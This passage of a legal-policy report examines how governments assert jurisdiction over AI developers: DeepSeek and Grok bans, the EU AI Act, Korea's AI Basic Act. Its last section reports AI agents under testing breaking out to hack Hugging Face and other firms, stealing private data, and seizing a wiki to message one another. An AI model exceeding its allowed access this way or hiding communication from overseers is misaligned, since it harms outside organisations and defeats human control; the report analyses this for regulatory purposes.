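A government can also restrict a model as a customer, without jurisdiction over the developer. In October 2026 the United States ordered its civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems on national security grounds, according to the Italian news site Blasting News' *USA blocca DeepSeek AI per sicurezza nazionale* (2026). The order did not stop the American public from using DeepSeek, but China's commerce ministry still objected, saying the ban broke an understanding between Presidents Xi and Trump (Blasting News' *Cina*, 2026).

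China has its own rule for shutting out foreign chatbots. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023 and cover services offered to the public in mainland China, wherever the provider is. Under Article 20, if a service from abroad breaks Chinese law or the Measures, the national internet regulator must notify the relevant bodies to take technical and other steps against it, which in practice means network operators can block it at the border.

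China's legal claim resembles Italy's, since both countries regulate a foreign company because it serves people on their territory. But the Garante addressed its orders to OpenAI and DeepSeek and depended on them to obey, while the Chinese regulator can turn to companies inside China and does not need the foreign provider's cooperation. The two countries also enforce very different standards. Chinese rules require AI output to uphold "core socialist values", and the regulator can use the same power to block an unsafe model or one that answers questions about the Tiananmen massacre.

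Article 20 has had little effect on ChatGPT because China already blocked the service and OpenAI did not offer it there. In July 2024 OpenAI also began blocking developers in China from using its models in their own products.

### Copies that a block cannot reach

Ten days before the Garante's order, DeepSeek published the weights of R1, the model that made its app famous. Anyone may use and modify the model and code free of charge, as the German privacy blog datenschutz notizen points out. The full version of R1 needs expensive servers, but DeepSeek also released smaller models trained on R1's output, some of which run on a laptop.

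The order concerns data that DeepSeek processes in running its own service, so it does not cover these copies. Someone in Milan who runs the model at home sends nothing to China, so DeepSeek has no data to stop processing. If an Italian company hosts the model for customers, it becomes responsible for their data, and the Garante can regulate it directly because it is in Italy. China is in the same position when a Chinese company runs an American open-weight model.

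This gap matters little for privacy, because the Garante worried mainly about what DeepSeek did with Italians' conversations, and using a local copy removes most of those worries. It matters much more for safety, because a person who wants help with an attack can use a local copy without visiting the website.

Only some of DeepSeek's promises to the AGCM, Italy's consumer authority, can affect downloaded copies of its models. The Italian warnings appear only on DeepSeek's own pages, so a downloaded copy does not include them. But if DeepSeek trains its next model to hallucinate less and publishes the weights, everyone who downloads it benefits, including people outside Italy. The promise to reduce hallucinations was also the vaguest. DeepSeek described its methods but set no target, so the AGCM would find it hard to prove a breach.

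### When a block changes what a company does

OpenAI had good reasons to return to Italy. It had started selling subscriptions in February 2023 and wanted ChatGPT to be the chatbot everyone used. The law the Garante was applying covers roughly 450 million people across the EU, compared with about 59 million in Italy, and a company that defied it in Italy could expect trouble in the other member countries. DeepSeek gave its chatbot away and had no European office or subscribers to protect, so it had little to lose if the Garante blocked it.

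A company weighs what a market is worth against what its regulator wants. South Korea has fewer people than Italy and does not belong to a bloc like the EU, but DeepSeek revised its policy to get its app back there. The Korean regulator had asked for changes that DeepSeek was willing to make. China is the largest market, but American developers have stayed out of it, partly because they would have to censor their models to get in.

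The Garante won only modest concessions from OpenAI, considering that it had banned the world's best-known chatbot. None of its nine conditions concerned the model's capabilities. But a country could also threaten a ban to demand tests for dangerous abilities, and a developer that wants the market and runs the model on its own servers might well agree.

Once a model's weights are public, the regulator can bargain only over the developer's next model. Bargaining works only if the developer wants access to the country's market enough to accept limits on a release that would earn it little there.

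## Grok's sexualised images: many regulators and one model at once

Italy's Garante acted mostly alone against ChatGPT and DeepSeek, but in January 2026 about a dozen governments acted within a month against the chatbot Grok because people were using it to make sexualised pictures of real women and children.

Grok's developer is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now a SpaceX subsidiary called SpaceX Super Intelligence. People use Grok on its own website and app, and on Musk's social network X. In December 2025 xAI gave all users tools to generate and edit images. Users found that they could reply to a woman's photo on X and ask Grok to undress her, and the Grok account would post the result publicly. A report cited by TechSpot put the rate at 6,700 such images an hour. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) counts at least 23,000 images of child sexual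 abuse.

### The first month

On 2 January French ministers reported the images to prosecutors and asked regulators to check whether X was complying with the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. India's technology ministry gave the company 72 hours to review Grok's safeguards and report back, but the deadline passed without a public update, according to Fortune (2026). On 5 January Ofcom, the British regulator, gave X until 9 January to explain how it was protecting British users. On 8 January the European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of the year (Tech Policy Press, *Tracking regulator responses to the Grok undressing controversy*).

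On 9 January X limited the Grok account's image replies to paying subscribers. Free users could still make sexualised images elsewhere on X and on Grok's own site. The British prime minister's office complained that X had turned an unlawful feature into "a premium service", as quoted in Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's X says it will sort of crack down*.

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia did so a day later. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. On 14 January California's attorney general announced another, and late that day X announced that it would restrict Grok further. The Philippines blocked Grok anyway on 16 January. All three countries had lifted their blocks by 1 February, by which time the European Commission had opened its own case.

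| Authority | Law | Link to its territory | What it sought or did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Rules for online services | Users and victims | Blocked Grok until it had safeguards | Lifted the block on 1 February |
| Malaysia | Communications law | Users and victims | Blocked Grok | Lifted the block on 23 January, after X added safeguards |
| Philippines | Child pornography and cybercrime laws | Users and victims | Blocked Grok | Lifted the block on 21 January, after xAI promised to remove some tools |
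| India | Information technology law | Users and victims | Demanded a review of safeguards in 72 hours | No public update at the deadline |
| Ofcom (UK) | Online Safety Act | X's British users | Opened an investigation; can fine X up to 10 percent of worldwide revenue | Still open in October, with a narrower scope |
| ICO (UK) | Data protection law | Use of personal data | Opened an investigation of X and xAI on 3 February | No decision reported |
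| European Commission | DSA, Articles 34, 35 and 42 | X's service in the EU | Opened an investigation of X's risk assessments on 26 January | Undecided on 3 December |
| Irish data protection regulator | GDPR | X's Irish company | Opened an investigation in February | No decision reported |
| French prosecutors | Criminal law | X's Paris office; content in France | Searched the office on 3 February; summoned Musk | Musk stayed away on 20 April; the investigation continued |
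| Canada's privacy commissioner | Privacy law | Use of personal data | Investigated Grok | Found in June that Grok had broken the law |
| California | State law | xAI's headquarters | Opened an investigation on 14 January | No decision reported |
| Virginia and Oregon | Consumer protection law | Local consumers | Sued Musk's companies on 23 November | Pending |

No authority had to rely on effects alone, because Grok had users in each of these places. But some links to a country gave its authorities more power than others. French police could search an office in Paris, whereas Clearview had no European office. Japan's government summoned X's local subsidiary on 9 January, but the country's AI law has no penalties, and a week later the government was still waiting for an answer. Ofcom's case is against X's Irish company, X Internet Unlimited Company, which, unlike 4chan, has British customers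 and revenue to lose.

Musk's companies argue that the users who ask for illegal images are responsible for them. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July xAI sued a South Carolina man accused of making child sexual abuse material with Grok. By November the company had brought at least three such cases. Who is responsible also affects jurisdiction. If only the user is to blame, a country whose citizens appear in the images has to find someone who may live abroad. If the design of the tool is also to blame, the country can act against the company in its own market.

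### Which changes applied worldwide

| Date | Change | Where it applied | Official action just before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 January | Only subscribers get image replies from the Grok account | Worldwide | The Commission's order on 8 January; Ofcom's deadline the same day |
| 14 January | The Grok account stops editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothes | Worldwide | Indonesian and Malaysian blocks; Ofcom's investigation; California's investigation the same day |
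| 14 January | Grok on X stops generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear or similar clothes | Only where such images are illegal | The same |
| By 19 March | Only subscribers can use the image tool on Grok's own site and app | Worldwide | No new official step against xAI in the days before, but three Tennessee teenagers sued on 16 March |

News reports did not clearly distinguish the two changes of 14 January. X's statement, quoted by DW, applied the editing ban to all users and the ban on generating images only to certain countries, but Associated Press' *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* describes the editing ban as local. X did not name the countries, as The Jakarta Post's *Musk dealt blow over Grok deepfakes but regulatory fight far from over* (2026) pointed out, so outsiders could not easily check whether it was keeping its promise.

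The distinction matters because X's local ban depends on where the user is, but the victim may be in another country. Suppose a man in a country that allows such images generates one of a woman in Britain. A ban that covers only users in Britain does not stop him, and she may suffer even if only people abroad see the picture. A worldwide ban protects her, but it also goes further than Ofcom could have required under the Online Safety Act.

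X's announcement did not cover Grok's own website and app. The next day, Gizmodo used the website to generate a picture of Musk in a bikini and then to remove the bikini. In June, the magazine Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes still available on the site. The subjects included celebrities and an American politician, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

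### What caused the changes

X tightened its rules twice in the week when official pressure was growing fastest, but the dates don't establish which government, if any, was responsible. Indonesia, Malaysia, Ofcom, the Commission and California all acted within seven days, while X also faced bad press, calls for Apple and Google to drop its app, and the threat of lawsuits. X could also have had a commercial motive for the change of 9 January. Virginia alleges in its lawsuit that limiting the tool to subscribers "simply made that generation profitable", according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images made with AI* (2026).

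X's wording is better evidence of why it acted than the dates are. X promised to block images "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", so national laws probably shaped that local ban. It did not cite local law as a reason for the worldwide editing ban.

It is unclear what the blocks in Asia achieved. Malaysia restored access after X added safeguards, but these may have been the ones it had already announced for everyone. The Philippine block came two days after that announcement, so xAI's promise to remove some tools may have been a further concession or a repeat of the earlier one.

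The best evidence that a regulator changed X's conduct concerns age checks for pornography rather than Grok's images. Ofcom found that in some circumstances accounts without age checks could still see pornography on X. X fixed this immediately after Ofcom raised it, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026). Ofcom added that the flaw was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had led to the investigation. The cause is much clearer than in January because X was responding to one specific complaint from one regulator.

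### Gaps that other authorities filled

Supporters of overlapping jurisdiction argue that one authority can act where another lacks the power, as happened in Britain. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the Online Safety Act mostly covers content that users share with each other or find through search. It generally does not cover images a chatbot makes for one person in private, except that pornographic services must check ages. Ofcom therefore could not investigate how Grok's own site and app created illegal images. The ICO could investigate this because data protection law covers the use of someone's photo whether or not anyone shares the result. Its investigation includes how xAI developed Grok. From 6 February, a new criminal law also applied to users in Britain who made or requested intimate images of people without their consent.

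Among the American lawsuits, Virginia's accuses the companies of misleading consumers about their safeguards. It says that X's January statements about its new restrictions were also "false, deceptive or misleading". Promises that X made under threat from foreign governments therefore became the basis of a claim at home. Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation. The companies reply that they keep adjusting their protections as abusers change tactics.

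Individual victims have also sued. The mother of one of Musk's children brought a case in New York, and a British member of parliament sued in June for misuse of private information. Other plaintiffs say Grok made naked images from photos taken of them as children (Hutchinson, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification*). Unlike fines, these cases could compensate victims. Clubic reports that SpaceX estimated its legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million, so the total cost is serious even though each country's share may be small.

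### Duplication, conflict and delay

Some work was duplicated, as critics of overlapping jurisdiction expect, because Ofcom, the ICO, the Commission, the Irish regulator and the French prosecutors were all investigating related conduct. EU law removed some of this duplication. As Politis' *'X' Rated* explains, once the Commission opens formal proceedings, national authorities lose their power to enforce the DSA against the same suspected breaches. That rule does not stop data protection regulators or criminal prosecutors, because they apply different laws. Ofcom and the ICO said they were working closely together but still ran separate cases.

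X could have satisfied all the authorities by banning these images everywhere, because no country required it to allow them. Their demands therefore did not conflict in the sense of *Hartford Fire*. Countries did differ on which images were illegal. Canadian MPs, for example, amended a criminal bill in the spring to cover "nearly nude" images but rejected a proposal to add other sexualised or humiliating ones. Authorities also responded differently to the changes that X announced in January. The Philippines and Malaysia lifted their blocks, but the Commission opened its formal case three days after Malaysia lifted its block.

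*The Grok Nudify Controversy*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, uses the affair to argue for international AI rules. A shared definition would make it easier to decide which pictures to block, but sexual images of children were already illegal in most of these countries. The bigger problem was enforcement. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs new rules, such as its December ban on AI "nudification" tools, or should enforce the ones it has.

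Enforcement was slow. Ofcom called its case a matter of the highest priority in January, but nine months later it had not issued even a provisional decision. Little of this delay seems to come from overlap between regulators. Ofcom has to collect evidence and let the company answer before it decides, whether or not other countries are involved. In October it dropped several questions about children's safety from the case to finish faster. Indonesia and Malaysia could act in days because they did not first have to prove that the company had broken its duties.

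Political pressure may matter more. In September the US Justice Department backed X's court challenge to an earlier €120 million DSA fine unrelated to Grok (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). Vergnolle fears that such pressure will weaken the Commission's enforcement in the Grok case too.

Under the DSA, a very large platform must assess the risks of its service every year, and before it adds a feature that could seriously change those risks. In *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission asks whether X sent it such an assessment before adding Grok's tools. According to Vergnolle, X's three annual reports never mentioned Grok, and one of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either part of X or closely enough related that X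 had to include it. If the Commission agrees, X will have to assess its next AI feature before users can misuse it, which the blocks could not achieve. But the duty applies to the platform, so it would not cover a developer that offered the same model only on its own website.

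## The EU AI Act: duties that follow from entering the European market

The EU's AI Act regulates models directly, so a developer cannot avoid it by keeping a model off social networks. The Act became law in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Its rules for general-purpose AI models, which can write, code and answer questions, apply once a company places a model on the European market.

### What counts as entering the market

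Article 2 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, covers providers that place such a model on the EU market "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union". A provider is the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. A provider places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of business, even free of charge. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines count providing access through an app, a programming interface or a download as placing a model on the market.

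The guidelines also cover developers that stay out of Europe while a customer builds their model into a product and sells it there. The developer still counts as the provider unless it had clearly ruled out use of the model in the EU, in which case the customer takes on the developer's duties.

A separate rule covers companies outside the EU when someone uses the output of their AI system in the EU. Freshfields, a law firm, states this rule only for AI systems, which are products built around a model, such as chatbots or hiring tools. In the hospital example, suppose E is an EU country and the developer blocks users throughout the EU. The attacker in C uses the developer's product to produce commands that shut down E's hospital. One could argue that the attacker used the output in E, since Article 2 does not mention intent. But Bird & Bird's *European Union Artificial Intelligence Act Guide*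 and the Act's preamble both describe the rule as covering output "intended to be used" in the EU, and the developer did not intend that. Even if the rule applied, it would bring in only the duties for systems, such as labelling and the ban on manipulative products. The duty to test a model for dangerous abilities would still not apply, because the developer never placed the model on the EU market.

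If D and E were both EU countries, selling in D would bring the developer under the Act even if it blocked users in E, because the Act treats the EU as one market.

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, must also test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents. The risks include help with cyberattacks and loss of human control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

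A developer cannot confine most of these measures to one country. The Act applies them when a model is sold in the EU, a ground for jurisdiction that other countries readily accept, so the EU does not have to show that a release abroad had direct or substantial effects in Europe.

### The representative and the copyright rule

A provider outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative there before it places a model on the market. Under Article 54, the representative keeps the technical documents for ten years and answers the regulator's questions. If the representative believes the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the regulator why. Free open-source models are exempt unless they carry systemic risk. The GDPR imposes a similar duty, which Clearview ignored, and a company unwilling to deal with European regulators could ignore this one too.

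The Act goes furthest beyond Europe's borders on copyright. EU law lets companies copy works for data mining unless the owner has reserved the right, for example through a machine-readable notice on a website. The Act requires providers to have a policy for respecting these reservations. *Recital 106*, in the Act's preamble, extends this requirement to any provider selling in the EU, "regardless of the jurisdiction" where the copying for training took place.

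Copyright law ordinarily follows the place of training, and MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) calls the mismatch an "extraterritorial gap". The recital is meant to close the loophole Rättzén found, in which a company trains a model where the rules are laxer and sells it elsewhere. EU courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles, but a recital cannot create a duty on its own. Article 53 requires only a policy "to comply with Union law on copyright" and does not mention training abroad, so a developer could argue that it complies with EU copyright law by making no copies in the EU. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* notes that the extraterritorial wording refers to the copyright policy, not to the separate duty to publish a training summary.

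*Getty Images v Stability AI*, decided by an English court in November 2025, showed the limits of ordinary copyright law. Getty, a picture agency, accused the London company Stability AI of training its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on millions of Getty's photographs. Getty dropped its main claim about training during the trial because it had no evidence that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom. It still claimed that Stability had imported an infringing copy by offering the model there. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that a file could be an "article" under the import rule, but held that the model was not a copy of the photographs because its weights did not store or reproduce them. Getty won only a narrow trade mark claim about watermarks in some generated images, and later obtained permission to appeal on the import point.

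Under English law, the outcome therefore depended on where the copying happened and whether the thing brought into the country was a copy. Recital 106 of the AI Act makes a company's right to sell a model in the EU depend on how it trained the model. The EU has made similar rules for other products, such as its ban on selling cosmetics that companies tested on animals abroad to meet EU safety rules. The AI Act gives photographers and writers no claim for damages, so they depend on the Commission to enforce it.

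### What the Commission can do

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the Commission's escalating powers. The Commission can demand documents. If these are not enough, or if its panel of independent scientists issues an alert, it can evaluate the model. It can then require the company to reduce a risk or, in the most serious cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also make a company's commitments binding, much as Italy's consumer authority did with DeepSeek's promises.

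*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, details how the Commission can inspect AI models and keep them off the market. Inspectors can ask for the source code, the weights and the same level of access as the company's own employees. They can require the company to switch off logs that would show it what they are testing, which makes it harder to prepare the model for the test. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if it sees a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach. Such an order would resemble the Garante's emergency order against ChatGPT but would cover the whole EU.

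The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Christoph calculates that Alphabet, Google's parent company, could owe more than €9 billion. A developer with €100 million in turnover could owe €15 million, five times what the percentage alone would allow.

Christoph notes that the Commission imposes these fines itself, whereas the GDPR divides enforcement among national regulators. So a developer could not move a case by opening an office in Dublin, as OpenAI in effect did with the Italian case. Collecting fines abroad would be as hard as it was with Clearview, but this is a smaller problem because any company covered by the AI Act has offered its model in Europe, and most such companies earn money there. The exceptions are developers that give their weights away and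 have no other business in Europe.

A recall would leave the attacker in C with the model. An order to reduce the risk could protect hospitals better, because the developer might retrain the model that everyone uses.

The AI Office has a small staff to exercise these powers. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites a Commission official who said the office had 145 people in July 2026, with 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in the regulation and compliance team. The Commission has asked for 38 more posts in the 2027 budget. Christoph reports that Pour Demain, a policy group, recommends at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. Outside experts can help with evaluations, but most people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the companies that make them, and the Commission has to consider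 whether experts have had contracts with the developer or any other provider in the previous twelve months.

### The first requests, and Mythos

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, supports that date because it reported that the requests had gone out that week. Some reports give 29 August or 1 September instead. The 29 August date probably comes from a LinkedIn post that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, made that weekend, and the Commission confirmed the requests to the press on 1 September.

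The EU required some developers of the most advanced models to explain how they keep people or AI systems from stealing the weights, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release. It also sent questions about copyright to more than thirty companies, particularly those that had not published a summary of their training data or had ignored informal inquiries. Virkkunen said the recipients were across the world, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). A company that ignores a request receives another one and can then be fined.

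In September, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems, a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, the Commission had not previously raised the possibility of a recall over specific incidents. It has not ordered a recall, and by 6 December it had sent both companies further questions but had opened no formal case against either. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that cases could begin in December or January.

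The Commission had less power in the spring, when European officials wanted access to Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic had announced the model in April 2026 and given it only to selected organisations, most of them American, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. When a Polish member of the European Parliament asked Virkkunen whether the EU had the technical capacity to oversee such models, she answered that access to models would become mandatory where necessary from August, as Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. By then Anthropic had offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

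That offer was voluntary, and ENISA does not enforce the AI Act. The new powers might not have settled the matter either, because lawyers dispute how far the Act covers models that a company has not released in Europe. Such a model can still endanger Europeans, but the Commission has a much weaker claim over a company that shows it only to American partners than over one that sells it in Paris.

### South Korea's wider claim and smaller fines

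South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It applies to acts abroad that affect the Korean market or users in Korea, a version of the effects doctrine. Korea's competition law has covered foreign conduct that affects the domestic market in similar terms since 2004, so legislators did not need to take the idea from the EU.

| | EU AI Act | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|
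| Link that brings in a foreign developer | Placing the model on the EU market | Acts abroad that affect the Korean market or users |
| Level at which the strictest safety duties start | More than 10^25 calculations in training | At least 10^26 calculations in training |
| Who must appoint a representative | Every foreign provider, except of free open-source models without systemic risk | Foreign companies without a Korean office that pass a size threshold |
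| Largest fine | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 30 million won (about €18,000) |

A company needs a Korean representative once it reaches 1 trillion won (about €600 million) in yearly revenue, 10 billion won in revenue from AI services, or a daily average of one million users in Korea. It can check these numbers in advance, as merging companies could in *Gencor*. If the representative breaks the rules on the company's behalf, Korean law treats the company as having broken them.

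The wording of the Korean Act could cover the developer that never sold its model in E. A hospital is not a user of a model that someone turns against it, but a week without patient records might count as an effect on the market. Even so, the Act alone would put little pressure on the developer. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, and even the largest fine would be trivial for a frontier developer. The ministry can also order a company to stop or correct a breach, but the penalty for ignoring that order is the same small fine. Access to the Korean market would probably matter more than the fine, as it did for DeepSeek.

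### The Brussels effect

Companies sometimes follow EU rules worldwide, although the EU requires this only in Europe. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the Brussels effect in a 2012 article and developed the idea in a 2020 book, *The Brussels Effect*. A company that must meet a strict rule to sell in Europe may find it cheaper to make one version of its product for the whole world. It then has a reason to lobby for the same rule at home, so that its local competitors face the same compliance costs. Other governments may copy the rule in response to such lobbying or for other reasons.

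Bradford argues that this happens only under five conditions. The market must be large, the regulator must be able to enforce its rules, and those rules must be strict. They must also cover something that cannot move away, such as consumers rather than capital. And it must be impractical or too expensive for the company to treat Europe separately.

The market condition holds for companies that sell access to their models but is weaker for those that give models away. In 2024 Meta released versions of its Llama model that could interpret images, under a licence that withheld rights from people and companies in the EU. Meta cited the unpredictability of European regulation, mainly privacy law. Leaving out Europe cost it little direct revenue.

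Enforcement capacity is the most doubtful condition. The legal powers are extensive, but the teams that must use them have about seventy people in total. Political pressure is another difficulty. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law in July 2026, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies, as Soares reports. The EU has also postponed the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028, although it left the duties for frontier models in place.

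Outsiders cannot easily judge how strict the duties are, because companies had begun similar work before the Act applied. Anthropic and OpenAI published frameworks for testing dangerous abilities in 2023. Both have signed the Commission's voluntary Code of Practice, which explains how to comply with the Act, as have Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. The signatures show that most leading developers formally accept the rules, and may also show that the rules require little beyond what they were already doing. California and New York have also passed laws for frontier developers, so a company that changes its practice may be responding to US state law rather than the Act.

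European consumers cannot move to escape the Act, and developers cannot escape it by training their models elsewhere, because its duties apply to models sold in Europe. This fits Bradford's theory well. But the Act protects Europeans less than similar rules on food or chemicals do, because those products mostly harm the people who buy them, while an AI model sold only outside Europe can still harm Europeans.

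The last condition holds for the Act's duties on testing and on securing the weights, because a developer cannot vary these by country. It does not hold for release dates, which are easy to vary. Google offered its chatbot Bard in 180 countries in May 2023 but did not bring it to the EU until July. If European duties cause a delay like that, people elsewhere get the model first, and Europeans face the risk of misuse before their regulator has any authority over the model. The delay does not reduce safety if the developer finishes its tests before the first release anywhere, but the Act sets their timing by the European release.

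Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, thought a Brussels effect was likely for parts of the Act, especially for large American companies selling systems that the Act classes as high-risk. They wrote before legislators added the final rules for general-purpose models, and the EU has since postponed the high-risk rules, about which they were most confident.

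American critics object to the effect whether or not it is strong. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, describes foreign digital rules that fall mainly on American firms as "non-tariff attacks". In 2021 its affiliate, the Center for Data Innovation, estimated that the proposed AI Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. That estimate predates the rules for frontier models, so it is weak evidence of their cost. The US government objects partly to who makes the rules. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry and said the United States would not accept foreign governments tightening their control over American technology companies.

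This argument resembles Justice Kennett's objection to worldwide removal orders and is similarly weak against duties to test a model or guard its weights. A developer that objects to the rules can also choose not to sell in Europe.

Defenders of the Act worry more that the Commission will not use it. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French organisation, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years, and that the Commission should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. In November several policy groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to follow the requests for information with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. In their letter, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they argue that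 the most demanding duties rely on companies' reports about themselves, which the EU has little ability to check. If the Commission cannot tell whether a developer ran its tests properly, the Brussels effect could amount to companies producing the same paperwork in every country.

Christoph sees a more useful way for European rules to spread. If the AI Office produces reliable information about a model, regulators in other countries could use it without repeating the work. That would help E most, since its market is too small for it to demand tests and it lacks the staff to run them. But the procedural rules protect business secrets and other confidential information, so E would see the results only if the Commission or the developer agreed to share them.

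## The 2026 agent intrusions: harm from models under test

The AI Act's strictest duties begin when a developer places a model on the European market. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers while the companies were testing them. The models were working as agents, carrying out long tasks on computers without a person directing each step. OpenAI never sold the model that did most of the damage and did not plan to sell it.

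### Where the harm landed

In July, while OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit software flaws, agents that were stuck on their tasks looked for answers on other companies' systems. One of these companies was Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took complete control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, much of it within 13 hours. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported no sign that the agents had altered the public models and datasets on its site.

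Hugging Face did not yet know whose agents they were. On 20 July, OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own tests, and it disclosed this the next day, according to its later account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). An internal research model drove most of the activity. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part, and its agents copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. The agents had earlier taken over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, an AI cloud company. The Stack's *OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face affected two other enterprise tech companies* reports that three technology companies were affected.

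OpenAI's agents were involved in two other incidents in the spring. They took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts there, using it to pass messages to one another. They stole nothing, and nobody has shown any measurable damage. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, after outside researchers had found it. On 11 September independent researchers reported that in May the agents had also targeted RubyGems, a public registry of software for the Ruby programming language, and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted attack.

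Anthropic announced on 31 July that its models had hacked into three outside organisations during testing (Fortune, 2026). A Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), lists a similar breakout by Meta's model Muse Spark.

### Countries with a claim over the Hugging Face breach

In the hospital example, a user in country C started the attack, but nobody outside OpenAI started this one, so it began in the developer's home country. Hugging Face is also American, with headquarters in New York and a subsidiary in Paris. OpenAI reported that the agents took credentials from Hugging Face servers in four regions, but it did not name the regions.

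| Country | Link to the breach | Ground for making rules |
|---|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI's seat and staff; Hugging Face's headquarters | Territory and nationality, over OpenAI; territory, over the harm |
| France | Hugging Face's subsidiary and staff in Paris | Effects; also territory, if the agents entered systems there |
| Any country hosting the servers | The computers that the agents entered | Territory, because the intrusion was complete there |
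| Any country with affected customers | Their data or accounts, if the agents obtained them | Effects |
| EU, as a legislator | OpenAI's sales in Europe | Territory, over the models on sale; disputed for the internal model |

Some of these claims are stronger than the ones D and E had, because OpenAI cannot blame a stranger for what its own agents did in its own test. Even under the Ninth Circuit's narrow reading of "direct", the break-in was a direct result of running the evaluation. Intent, which Judge Hand's test in *Alcoa* required, is harder to find because nobody at OpenAI meant to enter Hugging Face's systems.

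The server countries also have a better claim than country B, because the targeted machines were on their territory, while country B only hosted the developer's computers. Their connection is still partly accidental, since a company may rent servers in a country for speed or price and have no staff there. The wiki's language is an even weaker link, so Germany has a territorial claim over the wiki only if its owner or server is in Germany.

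None of these countries could have protected itself by controlling its market, even by banning OpenAI's products, because the agents chose targets where they expected to find answers to a test. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the General Assembly, warned in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that a local failure could spread across borders. It suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security.

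### Whether the AI Act covers a model that nobody can buy

Several passages of the Act favour OpenAI. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Huxiu's commentary concludes from this exclusion, and from the definitions of "provider" and "placing on the market", that the duties for model providers depend on a sale or release in Europe.

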